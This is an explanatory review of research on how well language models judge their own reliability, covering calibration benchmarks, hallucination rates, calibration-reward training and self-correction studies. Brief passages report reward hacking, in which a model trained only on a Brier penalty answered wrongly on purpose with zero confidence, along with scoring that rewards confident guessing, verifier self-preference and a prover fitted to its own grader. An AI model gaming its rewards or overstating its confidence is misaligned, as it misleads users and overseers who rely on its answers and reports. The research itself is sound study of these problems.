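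On average, the models were overconfident that their guesses were within a year of the right answer (34.2% confidence against a true chance of 9.6%) and underconfident that they were within 20 years (80.5% against 92.0%). Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model tested, gave a confidence of roughly 80% however wide the range was. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

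Some models had learned the life tables in training, which makes the comparison less fair. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Memory is unlikely to fully explain the low calibration errors, because the two Claude Sonnet models showed almost no such signs and still had ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06. LifeEval is also a narrow test of self-knowledge, because anyone who knows how widely lifespans vary can do well on it without knowing anything about their own reliability.

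### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts, with a leaderboard that reports calibration as well as accuracy. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between them:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2},$$

with the same symbols as in the ECE. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half the answers have no gap and half have a gap of 40 points, the ECE is 20 points and the root mean square is 28.

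When the test came out in early 2025, models got less than 10% of the questions right and had errors above 80 points, close to what they would get by giving every answer 100% confidence. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 44.3% with an error of 38, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 36.2% with an error of 47, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 46.4% with an error of 51. At Gemini's accuracy, a model that always gave 100% confidence would have an error of about 54, so Gemini's stated confidence was nearly useless as a warning. Another model on the leaderboard has an error of only 20 at almost the same accuracy (46.5%), so a model can evidently get about half of these hard questions wrong without being this overconfident.

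The test makes models look worse calibrated than they would on ordinary questions. Human reviewers considered only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong answers, and the test's makers partly confirmed the finding.

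Newer models are more accurate. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. As with the ECE, higher accuracy alone can lower the calibration error. If a model always claimed certainty, its error would fall from about 54 points to 20 as its accuracy rose from 46% to 80%.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

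Another kind of test lets the model decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right, which also include partial answers and refusals. This rate estimates how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

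Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. Subtraction gives the share of wrong answers, about 12%, and from that follows the hallucination rate. The same calculation works for two older models that Artificial Analysis tested on an earlier version:

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, earlier version | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
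| Claude Fable 5.1, earlier version | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers mostly because it knows more. When it doesn't know the answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The newer version of the test has fewer easy questions, so the improvement isn't due to an easier test.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behaves very differently, with a hallucination rate of 4%. A model can get a rate that low through excellent self-knowledge or by declining nearly everything. On the earlier version, the lowest rate (1%) belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably knew little. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is below the 64 to 67 that Fable 5.2 reaches at its three highest effort settings. To see whether Gemini declines the right questions, a researcher would have to make it answer them anyway. Its refusals were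 well judged if it then got most of them wrong, but merely cautious if it got many right.

A model's willingness to answer can change between versions while its net score barely changes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when neither could look anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

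Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which are hard to compare. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2% in the first archived copy and 2% about three hours later. The same revision lowered the rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. On the test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44, which means at most 28% of its answers were wrong. OpenAI's rate and this score can't be converted into each other because the questions and definitions differ.

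### Predicting success at a task

Knowing a fact is different from being able to do something. To judge whether it can repair a program, a model has to estimate how hard the repair is, how many steps it will take, and how likely it is to go wrong along the way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success at such tasks before they began, and asked them again during longer tasks.

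Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. On the longer tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success on these tasks, unlike on LifeEval.

Barkan and colleagues also let models accept or refuse tasks when failure was penalized. The models chose fairly sensibly given their own estimates of success. The main fault was in monitoring, because the estimates were too high and led the models to accept tasks they should have refused.

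### Games that need no confidence score

A model's stated confidence may imitate how people talk about certainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) avoids this problem with a method from animal research. Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so researchers let them decline difficult trials.

In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model learns how often the teammate is right. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. Ackerman knows from an earlier round which questions the model can answer alone. If the model can sense what it knows, it should mostly delegate the questions it got wrong in that round.

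A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for visible signs of difficulty using partial correlation, which measures how strongly two things vary together after removing what a third explains. The 17 models' decisions still tracked their own knowledge, but weakly. The strongest correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, so internal confidence accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in decisions. Results also varied between question sets. More recent models tended to do better, and some had a general bias against delegating that seems to come from post-training.

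The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman tells the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. A model that can predict its answer can avoid repeating it. In a control version, Ackerman says only that the previous response was lost. Because answers also vary by chance, the test measures how much more often the model changes its answer in the real game than in the control.

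Many models changed their answers more often, but they could have done so by answering at random, by picking something implausible, or by letting more noise into the choice. Ackerman checked for signs of each. For example, if a model was picking its next most likely answer, its second choices should be better than chance. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 passed every check on both sets of questions, and these models are now old. All three come from OpenAI, which suggests that a company's training methods matter more here than model size. Models that did well in one game did not reliably do well in the other.

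This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than a stated percentage, because the model has to use the information for a purpose it is unlikely to have practised. It isn't conclusive, because the controls may have missed some visible signs of difficulty, and a model might have learned in post-training which topics it tends to get wrong. The small effects are consistent with *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, which found that models' confidence reflects little beyond general difficulty.

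### How people compare

People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and they favor round numbers. Michael and colleagues found the same patterns in models. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval replies, and reasoning models did so in 61%.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots from before 2025. Both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, answered trivia questions and tried to identify drawings, and they estimated their scores before and after. The two groups were similarly overconfident. Afterwards, people tended to move their estimates towards their actual scores, but the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often did not. In the drawing game, Gemini's initial estimate was that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one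 on average, and its estimate afterwards was about 14.

People who struggle through a drawing game remember the struggle, and that memory may correct their estimate. A chatbot has only the text of the conversation, in which a wrong guess can read as smoothly as a right one. Later models do somewhat better when they are told during the conversation about their failures. In experiments by Barkan and colleagues, this made some models less overconfident and improved their decisions, while others did not change.

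Liu and colleagues present Ackerman and Cash as evidence on opposite sides of the debate over whether language models have metacognition, but the two results are compatible. A model can have a weak internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and still greatly overestimate its score. Steyvers and Peters conclude that people and models can look quite similar in their metacognitive behaviour, but that many differences remain.

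### Forecasting events that have not happened

A model may have seen a published test's questions or answers during training. Forecasting avoids this problem, since nobody knows the answer when the model responds. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with bots, which are programs built around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with a team of ten professionals leading a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

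Metaculus normally compares forecasters on a logarithmic scale. If the professionals gave probability $p$ to what actually happened and the bots gave it $q$, the professionals' lead on that question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

If the bots gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, a lead of 20 points would mean that the professionals gave it about 73%, and a lead of 0.26 points would mean that they gave it 60.2%.

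This is impressive evidence of accuracy, since the best bots together now assign about as much probability to what happens as a team of professionals does. It is weaker evidence of calibration, because a logarithmic score, like the Brier score, rewards both good calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Overconfident bots with better information could tie with better-calibrated professionals who knew less. Measuring the bots' calibration would require comparing their probabilities with outcomes across many questions, as the ECE does.

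The result also describes teams, and a well-calibrated team can contain overconfident members because individual errors partly cancel when ten forecasts are combined. Some of the skill may come from each bot's harness, the software around the model that can search for news or query the model several times. Forecasting questions are also mainly about uncertainty in the world. A bot can learn that governments rarely fall in a given month, and forecast 3%, without being able to tell whether its own summary of the news is right.

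## Where does a model's confidence come from, and can training improve it?

A language model first acquires something like confidence in pre-training. The training algorithm penalises a model for giving little probability to the text that comes next. If the model systematically gives one kind of continuation too much probability, moving some of it elsewhere lowers the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

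### Why a calibrated model still invents facts

Good calibration in this sense does not stop a model from making false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that it even makes some of them unavoidable. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. It uses the model as the sorter, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The two error rates are then related by

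$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate in sorting}-\frac{V}{E}-\delta,$$

where $V/E$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that one probability. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $V/E$ is tiny. If the training text doesn't contain the date, no pattern reveals it and the sorting is guesswork. A well-calibrated model must then often write a wrong date.

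The proof also implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared. Birthdays that appear often, such as Einstein's, don't cause this problem.

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, so a finished chatbot won't inevitably invent facts.

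### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not solved the problem because of how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it answers and zero if it declines, so always guessing gives it a higher average score. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest. It scores 60. If it guessed on the other 40 and got ten right, it would score 70 but also make 30 false statements.

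Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, that response could score lower than an answer containing errors. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the nine, because the calibration error published beside its accuracy score doesn't affect that score.

They propose naming a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

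$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 75% gives the same three-point deduction as zxsimon's bets (the paper prints two, which doesn't fit its own formula). The model with a 30% chance now expects to lose 1.8 points by guessing. The net score of AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

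This calculation shows what a model built to maximise its score would do. It doesn't show that test scores made actual models overconfident, and Kalai and colleagues offer no experiment in which different marking reduced false answers. The rewards used in training are a more direct cause, and they often have the same flaw. Automatic checks of mathematics or code usually reward only correct results. Human ratings add another bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

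### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Models contain signals they could use to decide when to decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few "directions" out of many thousands. These directions often correspond to recognisable concepts.

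Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, one direction was active for names such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for the non-existent player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the song "Turquoise Submarine".

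Strengthening the "unknown" direction while the smaller Gemma model was answering made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions came from the pre-trained version of Gemma but controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training connected an existing signal to declining.

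Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, later traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, they found evidence that a circuit makes the model decline to answer by default, and that recognizing the subject of a question inhibits this circuit. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* adds that recognition sometimes overrides the refusal when it shouldn't.

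Such mistakes are understandable, because recognising a name is different from knowing the fact being asked for. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. The familiar name could have led the models to answer even though they didn't know the title, but nobody traced the computation in that case.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

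If useful signals exist inside a model, training might teach it to use them. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what such training teaches. They gave multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic to ten small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), from the old Llama 2 to the recent Qwen3.5. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

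For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded two numbers. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Output consistency was how strongly its probabilities were concentrated on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a consistency of 0. One that gives 97% to a single wrong option out of four, and 1% to each of the others, has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

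They then trained a copy of each model, with a probe on its final activations, to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and options alone. They tested the copies on topics left out of training. On those topics, the confidence that the original models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the trained copies' predictions. Some of this gain may come from reading the activations instead of asking for a number, since the comparison changed both the training and the method. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so they served as separate monitors of the original models.

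On the medical questions, the monitors had learned to track the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. When Yax and colleagues plotted the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B against its accuracy, the points formed a U. Confidence was high on questions that the model reliably got right and lower on those where its answers varied, but it rose again on many questions with an accuracy near zero, where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions. Plotted against output consistency, the points lay almost on a straight line, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

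In arithmetic, confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was much closer to the training questions. It used easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and subtractions as well as harder multiplications. The medical test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, none of which were in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency.

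The same change appeared for individual questions. The further a test question was from the nearest training questions in meaning, the more closely confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. During training, the models' confidence also tracked consistency first. They learned to track accuracy only later, and only for familiar kinds of question.

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency first-person metacognition because it relies on the model's own state. Tracking accuracy resembles what an outside observer could learn from the model's record, much as a teacher knows which topics a pupil finds difficult. Only the first-person signal carried over to new subjects, but it can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Consistency is still useful because a competent model's consistent answers are mostly right.

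The experiment tested only small models, compressed to save memory, on multiple-choice questions. Larger models or open-ended questions could give different results, and a model that could reason before judging itself might notice some of these consistent errors.

### Making honesty the best policy

Yax and colleagues trained separate monitors, but a developer would prefer one model that both answers and reports its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method for this called RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

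$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right. The second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81.

Suppose the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives an expected reward of

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

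The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. If $p$ is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while reporting 100% gives 0.40. When $q=p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

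The correctness term is necessary because, with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, can fail even with the correctness term. It penalizes uncertainty so heavily that an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected reward of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score higher, at zero. On an artificial task of predicting random draws, a model trained this way nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. It didn't do this on ordinary questions, so the risk depends on the task.

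Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs in training so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the original model with one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and one trained with RLCR. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

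| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: right | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to improve calibration on HotpotQA only because the model gave more right answers. The model claimed 90% to 100% confidence almost every time, and its AUROC shows that these scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Its higher AUROC shows that its confidence scores separated the two better, which lowering every score by the same amount would not have achieved.

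Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. The benefit depends on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### From mathematics to general knowledge

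The average ECE of 0.21 on the other question sets is still high, and ECE varied widely between sets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics, and its ECE on other subjects was 0.25, down from 0.45 before training.

In *TTCL* (October 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Its ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.080 on AMC, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, it fell only from 0.873 to 0.730, and the model answered 13% of them correctly. These questions were harder for this model than Damani's other subjects were for theirs, which leaves more room for overconfidence. Even so, training removed only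 about a sixth of the calibration error, compared with more than two fifths in Damani's experiment.

Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. After RLCR training on factual questions, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.103 on AMC, slightly lower than the 0.131 it reached after training on mathematics. Practice on facts a model mostly gets wrong may teach it to report low confidence more readily, which also helps with hard problems, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

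Zhang and colleagues' solution, test-time calibration learning, trains the model further on the new questions without telling it the right answers. The model answers each question 32 times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and the target confidence for each answer is the share of attempts that agree with it. If 24 of the 32 attempts give the same date, the model gets the highest reward for stating that date with 75% confidence. The targets come mainly from earlier rounds of answers, so that the model can't easily raise its reward by giving the same answer more and more often.

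On Natural Questions, this reduced the ECE of the mathematics-trained model from 0.730 to 0.290, and accuracy rose from 13% to 15%. But the method trains confidence to match output consistency, so it has the weakness that Yax and colleagues found. If 30 of 32 attempts agree on a wrong date, the model learns to state it with 94% confidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training objective stays close to the ideal one as long as agreement among the attempts is close to the true chance of being right. When the attempts share a misconception, agreement is much higher than that chance, and the guarantee is of little use.

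### Matching the words to the uncertainty

Most users see a model's confidence only in wording such as "It was 1912" or "It was probably 1912", not as a percentage. Research on faithful uncertainty therefore compares how decisive the wording is with how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. If a model answers 1912 in six of ten attempts and gives other years in the rest, "probably 1912" is faithful, while "It was 1912" is too decisive. Calibration is separate because it depends on how often such answers are right.

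Kalai and colleagues give an example of a model's wording failing to reflect its uncertainty. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong and all without any sign of doubt. The disagreement suggested that the answers were unreliable, but someone who asked only once would not have seen it.

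Liu and colleagues report in their survey that prompting models to reflect on their own thinking can make their expressions of uncertainty more faithful. This could be an easy improvement, since it needs no new training. It would help with Kalai's birthday, where the model gave different dates. But if the model had given the same wrong date every time, stating it without doubt would have been perfectly faithful.

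## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes?

A model that gives the same wrong date in every attempt shows no sign of doubt, but it could still catch the mistake by checking its answer. To correct it, the model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. It can succeed at one task and fail at the next, just as a diner may see that a restaurant bill is too high but not find the dish that the waiter charged twice. Liu and colleagues describe a framework that separates these tasks by telling reasoning models to judge whether a solution is correct, identify steps that may be wrong, and outline the reasons for the error.

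### When a review pays

Suppose a model answers 100 problems, gets 80 right, and then reviews all its answers. It flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. It then corrects 40% of the flagged wrong answers and changes half of the flagged right answers to wrong ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 20 | 80 |
| Flagged as mistaken | 10 | 8 |
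| Changed by the review | 4 repaired | 4 spoiled |

The model gains four points and loses four, so the review achieves nothing. In Yang and colleagues' formula for revision, the share of wrong answers repaired, $r$, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the share of right answers spoiled, $d$, is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If $p$ is the share of first answers that are right, a review raises accuracy only when

$$\frac{r}{d}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

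Here both sides equal 4, so improving any of the four rates would make the review worthwhile. The model would gain two points if it flagged 75% of its wrong answers instead of 50%, repaired 60% of those it flagged instead of 40%, or flagged only 5% of its right answers.

False alarms can do more damage when a model is more accurate. If it starts at 95% accuracy, finding and repairing every error would gain it only a quarter of a point. With the original rates for wrong answers, it would break even if it flagged about 2% of its right answers instead of 10%.

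A low repair rate can also result from failing to locate errors. Suppose a model finds the faulty step in half of the wrong answers it flags and fixes 80% of those. It then repairs 40% of the flagged answers. Even if it fixed every faulty step it found, the rate would rise only to 50%, because in the other half it is working on the wrong step.

### Early models made their answers worse

By 2023, several research groups had reported that chatbots could improve their reasoning by criticising it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated such experiments without giving the models any outside feedback. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds.

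| | School mathematics: first answer | After two reviews | Common sense: first answer | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every model lost accuracy on both sets of questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The large losses on common sense probably also occurred because the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and a request to look for problems pushes a model towards one of them. After one review, Llama 2's score in mathematics ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% depending on the wording of the prompt.

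The earlier studies had found gains because their software compared each answer with the official one and stopped once the model was right, so a review could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But each question has five options, and two random guesses among those not yet tried would have raised its score to about 88%, so most of the gain required no insight into the mistake.

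Huang and colleagues found other comparisons that made self-correction look more effective than it was. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and got 83.0% of the problems right. A majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2% right. In a writing task, an earlier study had given the model the full requirements only when asking it to review its draft. When Huang and colleagues included them in the original request, the first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

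These results come from models that wrote a fairly short answer and then reviewed it when asked. Developers have since trained reasoning models to reconsider their steps while they work, and a more recent experiment measured the difference this makes.

### The same error in someone else's words

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether models miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them. Tsui took an error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and presented it to a model in two ways. In one version it was part of the user's message. In the other, the software inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. The blind spot is

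$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

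Models may correct errors in a user's message because they have to reply to it, whereas they can simply stop after stating an answer of their own. Tsui's design cannot separate this explanation from one based on who wrote the error, and Tsui limits the claim to the error's role in the conversation.

The inserted errors also make the problem look larger than it is in ordinary use. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest, regardless of who seemed to have made them.

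The blind spot may come from training data, because people who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in post-training datasets. The typical example contained none in ordinary datasets, but 170 in one dataset of text from reasoning models. After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Nearly all of these examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit.

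Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Other models could nearly match them if the software added "Wait" after the error, so they evidently already had the knowledge needed to correct it. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with its reasoning mode off, 79.3% with it off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with it on.

However, every problem in this test contains an error, so the test measures how often a model corrects wrong answers but not how often "Wait" would lead it to change right answers to wrong ones. In ordinary use, the software would add "Wait" without information about which answers are wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, "Wait" would mostly follow right answers.

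Tsui also compared the activations of two small models in the two versions of the test. The average difference gave a direction that represented whether the error was the user's or the model's own. Shifting the activations along it, towards the pattern for a user's error, made the models correct more of their own errors, while shifts in a random direction generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for improving self-correction don't explain why an error should be harder for a model to detect when the model produced it.

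### Reviews that confirm the first answer

A chain of thought full of "Wait" and "Let me check" may still end in the answer it started with. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that gets three quarters of the problems right should keep about three quarters of its answers. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics test, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its answers, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The share of answers a model keeps is therefore a poor measure of how well it reviews its work unless we also know which of those answers were right.

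Reflection can also do harm without changing the answer. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models reinforced their errors through flawed reflection and stated false claims with high confidence. A user who sees that the model has "checked" such an answer may trust it more, even though the check hasn't made it more likely to be correct.

A more structured review may help models correct their mistakes. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) prompted small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work in separate stages, and the number of successful self-corrections tripled. In blinded comparisons, people preferred this system for its trustworthiness and self-awareness 84% of the time. These results don't show whether the review does more good than harm, because that also depends on how many right answers it makes wrong, and people may prefer an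 answer because it sounds careful.

### Why checking can be as hard as solving

Self-correction is most promising where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve, but a completed one takes only a minute to check. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap. The gap is wide for programs with good tests, because software can run the tests. Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose have a narrow gap, since finding a subtle flaw may take as much understanding as writing a correct proof.

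Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning had given models full reward for a correct final answer, even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. These models still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. When the researchers asked their proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

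This resembles self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good ones from other sources. The comparison doesn't establish self-preference, though, because the verifier was specially trained to find flaws and might have caught more of them in anyone's proofs. A fair test needs independent grades, since a strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better.

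Self-preference is also a concern in research. On 91 competition-style problems, DeepSeek's finished model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. The model had learned to write proofs that earlier versions of this verifier would approve, so it had an advantage apart from any mathematical skill. Grades from human experts on other problems are better evidence.

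### Training a prover together with its verifier

DeepSeek first trained a verifier to check proofs, then used it to train a model to write them. Mathematicians scored each proof in a set of AI-written proofs as 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had fatal flaws. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict this score. Its reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

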